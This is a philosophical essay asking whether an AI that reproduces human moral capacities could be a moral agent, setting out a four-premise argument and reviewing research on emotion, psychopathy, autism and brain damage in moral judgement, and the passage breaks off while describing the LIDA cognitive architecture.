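# Can a system replicating human moral capacities show that AI can be a moral agent?

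## What a moral agent is, and the argument from copied capacities

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. Adult humans are the standard example, and philosophers and computer scientists have disagreed for decades about whether a machine could be one. One argument that it could is that people are moral agents because of abilities such as noticing harm, weighing reasons, feeling guilt and controlling their own conduct, so a machine that reproduced those abilities would be one too.

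Suppose someone builds such a machine and employs it as an attendant at a railway station. It notices a stranger on the platform who is crying and struggling to breathe. It weighs what it owes her against the errand it was on, decides the errand can wait, calls a medic and stays until one comes. A week later it mistakes a man's stroke for drunkenness and passes him by. When it learns the truth, it shows every sign of guilt. It apologises to him, keeps returning to what it missed, and from then on stops for people it would earlier have walked past. Some philosophers would say the machine needs nothing more to be a moral agent. Others would want to know whether it feels anything, whether its conduct is its own or its designers', and whether anyone has reason to take its apology as a real one. Part of the dispute is whether "notices" and "weighs", which are words for what people do, are literally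 true of the machine.

### Agents, patients and causes of harm

Philosophers have used "moral agent" loosely. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, collects uses that range from "someone of whom we expect moral conduct" to "someone who acts competently in moral matters" and "someone open to praise and blame", and she points out that one of these can apply without the others. She defines a moral agent as something that acts from moral reasons and is capable of moral responsibility. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) uses much the same two conditions for large language models (LLMs), the AI systems that developers train to predict the next piece of text and then usually train further to assist users and act for them.

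Acting for a moral reason takes more than noticing a morally important fact. Semler imagines a man choosing between two ways home, the quicker of which would injure a bystander. He might see that the bystander would be hurt and yet not count this against the quicker route. If he does count it against that route, he recognises a moral reason as a reason. He must also be able to act on that reason, and to choose differently when the reasons are different. Philosophers call this ability reasons-responsiveness.

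According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, to judge a person morally responsible for her behaviour is roughly to credit her with certain powers and capacities and to see the behaviour as arising from them in the right way. People usually respond with praise or blame. A person can cause an outcome without being morally responsible for it. If she flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect, she may not be to blame.

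A moral patient, by contrast, is a being that can be wronged and whose interests count morally for their own sake. An animal is a moral patient if unjustified harm to it wrongs the animal itself, regardless of how it affects anyone else (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Grounds of Moral Status*).

A thermostat that fails on a winter night may cause a death, but it is neither a moral agent nor a moral patient. It has no interests that anyone could set back, and *Moral status* gives the same reason why nobody can wrong a painting or a car. A toddler who pushes another child off a step also causes harm. He is a moral patient, since hurting him would wrong him, but he is not yet a moral agent. Semler observes that toddlers can act but lack moral concepts. An ordinary adult is both patient and agent, though sometimes she is only a cause, like the woman at the switch.

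Corporations are the hard case, because a corporation can adopt a policy, ignore a warning and poison a river, and people blame it as well as its managers. Several theories of group agency count corporations as moral agents without supposing that they feel anything. Semler does not decide whether these theories are right, but she holds that if corporations are not moral agents, it is not because they lack consciousness. She also notes the obvious objection that a corporation, unlike a machine, has conscious members.

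If companies are moral agents, they may well not be moral patients, meaning that nothing is owed to them for their own sake. Most writers assume that every moral agent is also a moral patient. Semler's *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), an Oxford doctoral thesis, finds no obvious ground for ruling out an agent that is not a patient, and *AI and the relationship between agency, autonomy and moral patiency* (2026) suggests that a non-conscious machine might be one. So proving that the station attendant is a moral agent would not settle whether its owners wrong it by switching it off.

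### Functional role and felt experience

Much of the case for machine moral agency relies on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role and not by what it is made of. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, functionalists think mental states are more like mouse traps than diamonds. A diamond has to be made of carbon, but a mouse trap can be made of anything that does the job. *Functionalism* (2004), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a simplified example in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be rid of the state, and wincing or moaning. Some kind of nerve activity may play that role in humans. On this view, if a silicon state played the same role in an android, the android would be in pain.

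One could treat guilt in the same way, as the state that a belief in one's own wrongdoing tends to cause, and that tends to produce a wish to make amends, painful attention to the wrong, and more care next time. Outward signs would not be enough, since a skilled actor can produce all the behaviour of pain without being in pain. Functionalists look to the internal states behind the behaviour and to how those states affect one another. The word "functionalist" has a second use in the debate about machines. *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (Behdadi and Munthe, 2020) uses it for the view that moral agency requires only certain behaviours and reactions, which a functionalist about the mind can reject.

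Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. A being that is phenomenally conscious of pain feels the hot stove as well as withdrawing its hand. The attendant might have a state with the full causal role of guilt, and we could still fairly ask whether there is anything it is like to be in that state. Some functionalists would reply that filling the role settles the question, but many philosophers who accept functionalism about beliefs are reluctant to accept it about feelings.

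### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

The usual reference for placing the attendant among existing and imagined machines is the classification in Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). An ethical impact agent is anything whose operation has good or bad consequences, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, like a cash machine that gives out the right amount of money. An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in a variety of situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. Moor illustrates this kind with the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before they act. A full ethical agent makes ethical judgements too, but it also has consciousness, free will and intentionality, the power of a mind to have thoughts about things.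 Moor's main example is a normal adult human.

In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan count a kettle as an ethical impact agent, the lowest category on this scale, because it can burn your hand. They note that it does not act in any meaningful sense. Their more important point is that explicit ethical agents, which are higher on the scale, vary in scope. A self-driving car that counted the pedestrians in each lane and swerved towards the fewer, on the ground that this maximises happiness, would be an explicit ethical agent within one narrow domain. An explicit ethical agent that could handle almost any moral situation, including new ones, would be the functional equivalent of a full ethical agent.

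The station attendant is close to that limit. If it falls short of full ethical agency, it must be because it lacks consciousness, intentionality or free will, not because of anything it fails to do. Moor thought robot ethics could make progress without settling whether robots can have those features, and for engineering purposes he was probably right. But anyone who wants to conclude that the attendant is a moral agent in the same sense as an adult human has to settle that question.

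### The argument from replication

The inference from "this system reproduces human moral capacities" to "AI can be a moral agent" has four premises.

- Premise 1 (inventory): Human moral agency rests on a certain set of cognitive and emotional capacities.
- Premise 2 (feasibility): An artificial system can reproduce that set.
- Premise 3 (possession): A system that reproduces the set has those capacities and does not merely represent them.
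- Premise 4 (sufficiency): Whatever has those capacities is a moral agent.
- Conclusion: AI can be a moral agent.

The argument is valid, which means that if the premises are true the conclusion must be true as well. By premise 2 there could be an artificial system that reproduces the set. By premise 3 that system would have the capacities, and by premise 4 it would then be a moral agent. In symbols, let A stand for "is artificial", R for "reproduces the set", H for "has the capacities" and M for "is a moral agent", with ◇ for "possibly" and □ for "necessarily":

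Premise 2: ◇∃x(Ax ∧ Rx)
Premise 3: □∀x(Rx → Hx)
Premise 4: □∀x(Hx → Mx)
Conclusion: ◇∃x(Ax ∧ Mx)

Premise 1 does not appear as a line of the proof. Its job is to say which set the other premises are about.

The boxes matter because the argument works only if premise 4 holds for any possible being, machines included. If the premise covered only beings that happen to exist, it could be true for the uninteresting reason that every being with the full set of capacities so far has been human.

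Validity also depends on keeping the meanings of two terms fixed. "The set" must refer to the same capacities throughout, which can be hard because a longer list makes premise 4 more plausible but premise 2 less plausible. If the list includes felt guilt, few would deny that a being with everything on it is a moral agent, but premise 2 then requires building a machine that feels. "Reproduce" must also keep its meaning. A machine might reproduce a capacity's outward behaviour, its functional organisation, or the physical mechanism behind it. Behaviour is the easiest of these to copy but gives the weakest support to premise 3, while the mechanism is the hardest to copy and gives the strongest support. The argument would be invalid if "reproduce" meant copying behaviour in premise 2 and copying the mechanism in premise 3.

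If the attendant existed and reproduced the set in the required sense, that would establish premise 2, since whatever is actual is possible. Premises 3 and 4 would remain as doubtful as before.

### What humans have besides the capacities

The connection between premise 1 and premise 4 is the weakest part of the argument. If human moral agency rests on certain capacities, people would not be moral agents without them, but it does not follow that anything with those capacities is a moral agent. Fire depends on oxygen, for example, but oxygen alone does not make a fire. In human beings, the moral capacities come with feelings, a personal history in which upbringing and past choices shaped those capacities, and a community whose members make demands on one another and answer for what they do. The capacities may make someone a moral agent only when combined with these other things.

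Semler warns against the related mistake of assuming that whatever suffices for moral agency in humans is necessary for it everywhere. Her warning is a good reason not to insist that a machine have human feelings or a human childhood just because we do, but it doesn't support premise 4. We have only our own species as an example, so it is hard to tell which of the traits found together in humans make us moral agents.

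Community is a special problem because an engineer cannot build it into a machine. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that an artificial system's capacities matter less than whether it occupies a position in a normative practice, a standing that people confer as they keep track of one another's commitments. On this account, the attendant could have every item on the inventory and still not be a moral agent, much as someone who knows all the law is not a judge until she is appointed.

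Semler's thesis defends capacities against relational views of this sort. More people now keep pigs as pets, for example, and hold them in higher moral regard. She argues that these new friendships let people see the intelligence and ability to learn that made the friendships possible, but did not give pigs their moral status. Similarly, someone who warms to a voice on the telephone will withdraw her regard when she discovers that it was automated. Communities also have a history of excluding oppressed people on the pretext that they could not form the right relationships.

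These replies are strong for moral patients, and Semler acknowledges that the relational literature is mostly about patients, but they are less decisive for agents. A pig can suffer whether or not anyone takes an interest in it, but it is not obvious that a being can be answerable when there is nobody for it to answer to. The telephone case applies to agents too, because a community that accepted the attendant's apology could be mistaken about what the attendant is capable of. This suggests that capacities are at least part of what standing in the community requires, and Stenseke has proposed a theory that combines capacity-based and practice-based accounts. Behdadi and Munthe would drop the search for conditions altogether and ask how far people should include machines in practices of responsibility. That is a useful question, but answering it would not tell us whether premise 4 is true.

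### The possibility claim and the claim about a given system

The argument's conclusion is that some AI could be a moral agent, which does not imply that any particular system is one. Semler's thesis opens with an extraterrestrial, TJ, who speaks English and deals with humans but whose inner workings scientists do not yet understand. We might all agree that an extraterrestrial could be a moral agent and still not know whether TJ is one. We would have to find out which capacities TJ has, and decide whether it would matter if TJ's brain turned out to consist of gummy worms.

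Semler accepts that an AI could be a moral agent but denies that existing systems are. She argues that they lack the mental states that intentional action requires and have only a minimal level of the moral competence that moral agency demands. She was writing in January 2025 about the LLMs and reinforcement learning systems (which learn by trial and reward) of the time, so her verdict needs checking against each new generation. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, also denies that LLMs are moral agents, but his objection does not depend on how well they perform. He argues that probabilistic mappings from inputs to outputs fully characterise how LLMs operate, and that LLMs do not own what they produce as commitments. If he is right, the objection also applies to any later system that works in the same way, though it might not apply to one that works differently.

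One genuine success would prove that AI moral agency is possible, and failure in every system so far would not rule it out. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) is cautious about this possibility. It treats free will as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, which also requires moral cognition, a capacity that non-human animals largely lack. It allows that AI systems with free will may eventually become candidates for responsibility.

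### Who rejects which premise

Virtue ethicists in the tradition of Aristotle are uneasy with premise 1, because they think of moral competence as a practical skill and not as a set of capacities. Rationalists, who follow Kant, and sentimentalists, who follow Hume, can both accept premise 1 but disagree about whether reason or emotion matters most in the inventory. Those who think morality can't be codified, and that moral deliberation therefore can't be programmed, reject premise 2. Philosophers who, like Keshet, think the apparent meaning of a machine's states is derived and not intrinsic reject premise 3. Those who think moral agency requires consciousness reject premise 4 if the inventory omits felt experience, and usually reject premise 2 if the inventory includes it. Critics who think a designed thing can never be the true source of its conduct reject premise 4 whatever the inventory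 contains. Relational theorists also reject premise 4, because they think no list of capacities amounts to a standing among people. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who defend a "mind-less morality", reach the conclusion without premise 1, because they don't think a moral agent needs the human inventory. Functionalists about the mind who also think capacities are sufficient for moral agency can accept all four premises, provided that the inventory contains only functional roles.

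## The thinking and the emotions behind human moral judgement

According to Premise 1 of the argument from replication, human moral agency depends on a set of cognitive and emotional capacities. Replicating them requires knowing which capacities they are. The usual candidates are noticing what matters morally, inferring other people's mental states, weighing reasons, empathy, guilt and indignation, and self-control. Few writers would leave out noticing, reasoning or self-control, and they disagree mostly about the emotions. Much of the evidence comes from people whose emotions or social abilities are unusual because of brain injury, psychopathy or autism.

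### The candidates

To act on a moral reason, a person must first notice it, and that takes moral concepts such as wrongness. Semler thinks having such concepts plausibly involves at least the ability to tell moral norms from conventional ones. The psychologist Elliot Turiel devised the standard test of this ability in the 1970s. *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that the experimenter describes an act, such as one child hitting another or a child wearing pyjamas to school, and asks whether it is wrong. She then asks whether it would still be wrong if the head teacher allowed it, and whether it would be wrong in another school. By age four, most children answer that hitting is wrong whatever the teacher says, usually because it hurts, and that wearing pyjamas is wrong only where someone in authority forbids it.

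Reading minds matters because people judge acts partly by what the agent believed and intended. A woman who poisons a friend's coffee because she thinks the powder is sugar has done something very different from a woman who means to poison her friend but uses sugar by mistake. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of lesion studies, reports that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, tend to judge accidental and attempted harms by their outcomes rather than by what the agent believed and intended.

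Weighing moral reasons seems to take more than general intelligence. The usual example is psychopathy, a personality disorder whose features include superficial charm, guiltlessness, lack of empathy and poor impulse control. Wonderly notes in *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason* that people with psychopathy reason perfectly well about means and ends and typically score at least average on intelligence tests. Yet theorists tend to agree that they cannot competently recognise or respond to moral reasons.

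The word "empathy" covers at least two abilities. Bollard (2013), in *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency*, separates cognitive empathy, the ability to take someone's perspective and work out what she thinks or feels, from affective empathy, an emotional response that fits what she feels. If a friend is crying because her dog has died, cognitive empathy lets someone see that she is sad and why, and affective empathy is the compassion that may follow. A confidence trickster needs cognitive empathy but not affective empathy.

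People feel guilt about their own wrongdoing, which prompts them to apologize, and indignation about other people's, which prompts them to protest. Self-control is separate from both emotions. The meta-analysis *Executive functions in psychopathy* found small deficits in planning and in the ability to hold back a response, but these were linked to the impulsive and antisocial traits of psychopathy. The interpersonal and emotional traits were linked to no deficit and sometimes to better performance, so a person can evidently be emotionally cold and still have good self-control.

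### Reason first or emotion first

Rationalists hold that moral judgement depends essentially on reason. For Kant, a moral agent acts only on principles that she could will everyone to follow, so she acts for reasons she would regard as valid for anyone in the same position. Sentimentalists hold that moral judgement depends essentially on emotion. Hume thought that morality was founded on sympathy, which is close to what people now call empathy.

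Turiel explains his own results in rationalist terms. Suppose a child sees another child pushed off a swing. She connects the victim's pain with pain she has felt herself, compares what happened with what would have happened without the push, prefers the outcome without the push, and infers that people ought not to push each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this doesn't explain why the child prefers the outcome in which nobody gets hurt, or how she gets from a preference between outcomes to a conclusion about what people ought to do. A sentimentalist can easily explain the preference by saying that the sight of suffering upsets the child.

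The philosopher Shaun Nichols built a theory on that answer. He proposed that children learn most rules from their elders, and that some of these rules acquire a special status because breaking them arouses strong feeling. If so, people should treat disgusting acts much as they treat harmful ones. Nichols described a dinner guest who spits in his water glass before drinking from it, and his participants tended to think this wrong even if the hosts had said it was fine. But Royzman, Leeman and Baron repeated the experiment in 2009 and also asked whether the act had affected anyone badly. Seventy-one per cent thought it had affected the other guests, and these participants were more likely to condemn it despite the hosts' permission. In a further experiment, they measured people's sensitivity to disgust two weeks beforehand, and it no longer predicted whether people would think the act wrong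 in a society that accepted it. Nichols's participants may therefore have condemned the act because they thought it harmed the other guests, rather than because it disgusted them.

In 2001 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt proposed the social intuitionist model, in which a moral judgement usually comes from a quick, automatic, emotionally charged intuition, and reasoning comes afterwards, mostly to justify the judgement to other people. Some of the evidence that best fits this model comes from Turiel's own group. In 1991 Turiel, Hildebrandt and Wainryb asked American students about incest, and a substantial number said it was wrong in every country, whatever the law. When asked why, they typically appealed to custom or to what is biologically or psychologically normal, rather than to harm, justice or rights, which are the kinds of reason that moral judgements come from on Turiel's theory.

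In Joshua Greene's dual-process model, moral judgement draws on a fast emotional process and a slower, deliberate one. Greene and his colleagues started from two versions of the trolley problem. In the switch case, a runaway train will kill five workmen unless you divert it onto a siding, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, you can save the five only by pushing a very large man onto the track. Far more people would divert the train than push the man, though both acts sacrifice one person to save five. Greene argues that the thought of pushing someone to his death triggers an emotional response against it, while the deliberate process counts lives. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) describes the brain-scanning experiments that Greene's group published in 2001. Cases like the footbridge produced more activity in regions then associated with emotion,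 and cases like the switch produced more in regions associated with working memory. People who approved of the emotionally aversive act also took markedly longer to answer.

These views lead to different expectations about a person who loses most of her social emotions. If emotion only follows judgement, as some rationalists suppose, her verdicts should stay the same, although she might stop acting on them. If Haidt is right, her verdicts should change widely, because she has lost their usual source. Greene's model implies a selective change, in which she becomes more willing to push the man but responds to the switch case as before. On the strictest sentimentalism, she would no longer make moral judgements at all and would only be reporting what other people call wrong.

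### Damage to the prefrontal cortex

*Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) tested these expectations on six patients whose ventromedial prefrontal cortex had been damaged on both sides of the brain in adulthood. The patients' IQs ranged from 84 to 143, and they still knew social and moral norms. But a neuropsychologist who did not know the hypothesis rated five of the six as severely impaired in empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and the sixth as mildly to moderately impaired. The study compared them with twelve patients with damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve healthy people.

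Everyone read 50 scenarios: 18 with no moral content, 11 "impersonal" moral dilemmas like the switch case, and 21 "personal" moral dilemmas that involved a more emotionally aversive act. The three groups did not differ on the non-moral or the impersonal scenarios. On the personal ones, the odds that a patient with ventromedial damage would approve the act were 2.8 times those of a healthy participant and 3.3 times those of a patient with damage elsewhere.

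The patients differed from the comparison groups only in the hard cases. In eight of the personal scenarios, such as abandoning a baby to escape the burden of looking after it, almost everyone in the comparison groups rejected the action, and the patients always did. In the other 13, such as smothering a baby to save a number of people, opinion was divided, and the patients' odds of approving were about five times those of either comparison group. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on explicit rules, one against harming people and one in favour of saving as many as possible. These rules clearly forbid abandoning the baby but conflict over smothering one to save others, and a patient who feels little aversion to the act is more free to choose the option that saves more lives.

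This seems to support Greene's view and to challenge the view that emotion plays no role in moral judgement. It also counts against the idea that people without normal social emotions cannot tell right from wrong. Utilitarian philosophers defend pushing the man on principle, so willingness to push him is not a sign of moral incapacity.

However, six patients is a very small sample, and the wording of the task matters. Participants answered the question "Would you … in order to …?", which asks about a choice. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports a study in which 102 students answered both that question and one about whether the act was acceptable. Students with more psychopathic traits, especially emotional ones, were readier to say that they would sacrifice someone, but no readier to call the sacrifice acceptable. The patients' injury may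 likewise have changed what they would do more than what they thought was right.

The same kind of patient behaves quite differently over money. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. Patients with ventromedial damage refuse unfair offers more often than other people do. A 2008 review, *The role of social cognition in decision making*, concludes that a simple explanation based on altered emotional responsiveness does not seem viable. Koenigs and colleagues had already proposed a more complicated one in 2007, in which the damage reduces concern for others and also weakens control over anger at how one is treated oneself. That is plausible, and it is a reason not to treat "emotion" as a single capacity, since the same injury can weaken guilt and strengthen something close to indignation.

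Studies of other patient groups give the emotional explanation some support. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) studied people with damage to the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory. These patients were significantly less likely than healthy people to approve of sacrificing one person to save several, and skin measurements showed greater emotional arousal during the task. A systematic review from February 2026, *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, includes a study of 13 people with behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia, which damages the front of the brain. They gave more utilitarian answers than 19 healthy people even in low-conflict cases, where Koenigs and colleagues' patients had answered normally. Perhaps more widespread brain damage impairs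 knowledge of the rules as well as the feelings.

Greene's theory has faced stronger challenges than the claim that emotion matters. Quinlan and Cohen object that researchers label an answer "utilitarian" or "deontological" and then infer from the label how the person was thinking. That inference is safe only if people use no other kind of reasoning, each kind always leads to the same answer, and nobody makes mistakes. Someone who pushes the man might be counting lives or answering at random. Quinlan and Cohen also note that Greene's scans compared types of scenario, not types of answer, so they did not show different brain regions at work in people who chose to act and people who refused. Experiments that hinder or encourage deliberation test the theory more directly. If counting lives takes deliberate effort, utilitarian answers should become less common when deliberation is hindered and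 more common when it is encouraged. Rehren's meta-analysis of such experiments found an overall effect in the predicted direction, but it was not statistically significant, even among the personal dilemmas that should suit the theory best.

Recent work also makes it harder to say that patients with ventromedial damage have stopped caring. In *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026) showed 13 of these patients pictures of child refugees. Before each picture, the patients chose whether to attend to what the child was feeling or describe how the child looked. They chose feelings 47 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for patients with damage elsewhere and 37 per cent for healthy people. The groups did not differ reliably, although the researchers had expected the patients with ventromedial damage to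 avoid the feelings. These patients may be less able to empathise but just as willing to try, at least in a laboratory.

### Psychopathy and the rules that matter

Psychopathy seemed to offer a clearer example of a mind with intact reasoning and no moral emotion. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave a version of Turiel's test to ten psychopathic offenders and ten other offenders, all in custody for murder or manslaughter. The others distinguished moral from conventional transgressions as ordinary adults do, but the psychopaths responded to both in the same way. *Psychopaths and blame* explains that the psychopaths were, oddly, too strict, tending to say that no transgression would be acceptable, whoever permitted it. Many researchers took this to mean that people who feel nothing for victims cannot see why hurting someone is worse than breaking a rule.

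Some philosophers drew large conclusions from Blair's study of twenty prisoners. Neil Levy argued that psychopaths do not understand what makes a moral norm moral and that there are grounds for excusing them from moral responsibility altogether. Cordelia Fine and Jeanette Kennett concluded that psychopaths are not moral agents. Others thought that Blair's findings, even correctly interpreted, would not excuse anyone. Manuel Vargas and Nichols, for example, pointed out that people readily blame those who break merely conventional rules.

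An offender who wants to impress the experimenter has a motive to condemn everything, which would produce Blair's result without any failure of understanding. In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) therefore gave 109 offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy a forced-choice version of the test, designed to leave less room for strategic answers. Total psychopathy score did not predict how well the offenders did, but IQ and some narrower components of psychopathy did. They concluded that there were not enough data to infer that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

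Studies using other tests found similar results. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with atypical answers to sacrificial dilemmas and at 0.10 with less developed moral reasoning. It therefore accounts for under 3 per cent of the variation in answers to the dilemmas and 1 per cent of the variation in moral reasoning (the squares of the correlations). If psychopaths' strikingly immoral conduct stemmed from an inability to make moral judgements, these correlations should have been far larger.

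Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser found in 2010 that psychopathic offenders answered moral dilemmas much as other people do. Their explanation was that psychopaths know what is wrong and do not care. Another is that the tests are too easy to pass by rote. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (2015) argues that standard dilemmas test abstract principles, and reports that psychopathy did affect answers to questions about causing people distress. Both explanations could be true, because someone could understand the principles well and still have a poor sense of why frightening a person is bad.

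The assumption that psychopaths lack the capacity for empathy has itself become doubtful. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* summarises a systematic review that found little evidence that people who score high on the standard psychopathy checklist differ from others in this capacity. Eisenbarth, Carrington and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types*, likewise describe the findings on reduced emotional reactivity as inconsistent. Scheffer and colleagues mention experiments in which psychopathic offenders did not empathise spontaneously but did when the experimenters encouraged them to. If psychopaths can empathise but mostly don't, their near-normal judgements do not prove that people can make moral judgements without empathy. Their bad conduct also doesn't show that moral agents need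 the capacity for empathy, because what psychopaths lack might be the habit of using it.

### Autism and the two kinds of empathy

Kennett (2002), in *Autism, empathy and moral agency*, argues that empathy is not necessary for moral agency. Autistic people, she says, lack empathy but are not amoral, and many have a strong sense of duty and care about treating others properly. So a lack of empathy cannot be what makes psychopaths amoral, as is commonly thought. Kennett thinks psychopaths instead lack the "reverence for reason" that autistic people have, which is a concern to find out what they have reason to do and to do it. She takes this to favour Kant's account of moral agency over Hume's.

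Bollard and Elisa Aaltola both reject the premise that autistic people and psychopaths lack the same thing. Bollard reviews evidence that autistic people often have difficulty with cognitive empathy while their affective empathy is largely intact, and that psychopaths have the opposite profile. In one experiment, parents playing with their children pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer. Autistic children were less likely than other children to notice, but those who did notice responded with emotion and offered comfort just as often. In another, autistic participants had trouble inferring what people in photographs were feeling, but they reacted as strongly as anyone else once the experimenters told them. Jim Sinclair, who is autistic, describes the difficulty as "not understanding rather than not caring", and Bollard adopts this description.

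Aaltola (2014), in *Affective empathy as core moral agency*, uses the distinction to argue that affective empathy in particular is necessary. She also responds to the objections that psychopaths' main limitations are rational, that much ordinary moral behaviour has nothing to do with empathy, and that reason has to take over when empathy fails. She proposes a model with several tiers, in which affective empathy is the baseline and other abilities build on it. Bollard suggests that affective empathy helps to explain why autistic people revere reasons.

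The distinction defeats Kennett's argument as it stands, because if autistic people have affective empathy, they cannot be an example of moral agency without it. But this does not show that affective empathy is necessary for moral agency. To show that, Aaltola needs a case in which lacking it removes moral agency. Her main case is the psychopath, and it now seems less certain than it did in 2014 that psychopaths lack empathy. Autism does support the more modest conclusion that a moral agent need not be especially quick at working out what others think and feel. *Fine Cuts of Moral Agency* cites considerable evidence that at least many autistic people have moral understanding and are rightly held accountable.

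### Cause, teacher or ingredient

People who say that morality depends on emotion may mean that emotion usually causes moral judgements, that nobody could learn to make moral judgements without emotion, or that a moral judgement consists partly of having the right emotion. Each claim could be true without the others, and they have different consequences for anyone trying to reproduce human moral capacities.

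There is good evidence that emotion causes moral judgement in a limited range of cases. Dulled social emotion made the patients studied by Koenigs and colleagues more willing to accept emotionally aversive sacrifices, but it did not change their views on easier questions. This does not show that emotion *usually* causes moral judgement. If emotion is only a cause, a system without emotions could in principle reach the same judgements in some other way, much as those patients apparently did for most of the scenarios.

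Those patients had all grown up with normal brains, however, and may have been relying on what they learned then. A review, *The neurobiology of moral sense*, reports that similar damage before the age of 16 can lead to severe antisocial behaviour that persists despite repeated attempts to correct it. This fits the theory that children learn not to hurt people because other people's distress is unpleasant to them. The evidence isn't decisive, because the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is also involved in other things, including working out what rewards are worth. *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others* (Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) links it to broadly social learning, and a child who could not learn from rewards would have trouble acquiring morality even with normal feelings. If the developmental claim is true, it bears mainly on machines that have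 to learn morality roughly as children do, since a machine that copied a competent adult might not need to learn it that way.

The constitutive claim is the most demanding. Allan Gibbard defended a version of it, on which to judge an act wrong is to judge that it would be rational for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to resent him. Nichols objected that children do not understand guilt until about seven but pass Turiel's test by four, so they must be making moral judgements without any idea of guilt. His objection assumes that the test identifies moral judgements, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that any version of it does so reliably. A defender of Gibbard could also say that four-year-olds do not yet make full moral judgements, only "proto moral judgments", a phrase Victor Kumar uses of psychopaths.

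Experiments on patients cannot settle whether moral judgement requires emotion, because rationalists and strict sentimentalists would classify the results differently. If a man who cannot feel guilt says that it would be wrong to abandon a baby, a rationalist would count this as a moral judgement, while a strict sentimentalist would say he is only reporting the rules. Rationalists can still give emotion a role, though. Coates (2017), in *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, argues that their best reply to the evidence on psychopaths is to accept that responding to norms of reason involves affect. On that view, a person who sees that an act would be cruel but feels no reluctance to do it is responding badly to a reason.

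### The shortest and the longest list

The shortest list that the evidence allows has five items:

- noticing morally relevant features, with enough grasp of moral concepts to tell a moral rule from a convention
- reading minds well enough to separate intended harm from accidental harm
- weighing reasons against one another
- caring about the result, so that judging an act wrong counts against doing it
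- self-control

Even on a rationalist view, moral agency requires caring. A moral agent acts for moral reasons, and someone who judged every case correctly but remained unmoved would never do that. But the caring need not be empathy. The reverence for reason that Kennett describes would be enough if it can exist in a person who feels nothing for other people, though the autistic people she discusses do not show that it can.

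The longest defensible list of moral capacities adds affective empathy, guilt and indignation, along with the ability to learn from all three. Whether these emotions must be felt or need only play the right causal role remains open. The list excludes subtle mind-reading, which many autistic moral agents manage without, and the usual reluctance to push a man off a footbridge. Affective empathy has the strongest case for inclusion because it most simply explains why anyone cares about other people's pain. Guilt is harder to assess. Four-year-olds condemn hitting before they understand guilt, which suggests that moral judgement can begin without it. But four-year-olds are not yet moral agents, and guilt may be part of what they still lack.

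## How far machines reproduce moral thought and feeling

According to Premise 2 of the argument from replication, an artificial system can reproduce the capacities behind human moral agency. Some researchers start from a theory of the human mind and design a program whose parts match it. Companies that make LLMs instead train a large network on human writing, then find out what it has learned. The designed systems look more like the mind, but many of their moral components had not been built when their designers described them. LLMs answer moral questions every day, but it is hard to find out what produces the answers.

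### A moral decision in LIDA

Stan Franklin's research group at the University of Memphis developed LIDA as a general model of human cognition. It is based on the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, which describes the mind as many specialised processes that run at once and compete to have their contents broadcast to all the others. In *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, Wallach, Franklin and Allen explain how LIDA could make moral decisions with the same mechanisms it uses for other decisions.

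Suppose your employer has a licence for Photoshop, you have learned to use it at work, and you feel the urge to copy it onto your home computer. LIDA would process this situation in overlapping cycles of about a third of a second each. Each cycle starts when simple detectors respond to features of the scene and activate nodes in a network called perceptual memory. Each node stands for something like an object, a category or an action. Nodes that become active enough pass into a workspace, where they call up related memories. Small programs called codelets then assemble these nodes and memories into a model of the situation.

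Feelings are nodes in the same network. Each is either positive or negative, and its activation at any moment is the strength of the feeling. Distress at running out of air is one node, and relief at the next breath is another. When a feeling and an object receive attention together, the link between them grows stronger, which is how LIDA acquires values. Someone whose parents scolded her for stealing might have a strong link between taking things and shame.

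The model of the situation usually contains too much to act on, so parts of it compete for attention. Codelets gather related items into coalitions, and any feelings in a coalition add to its strength. LIDA broadcasts the contents of the strongest coalition to the rest of the system. The broadcast matters most to procedural memory, which stores templates that each pair an action with a context and an expected result. Templates whose context fits the broadcast become candidates. Feelings again add weight to these candidates, and the system selects one action.

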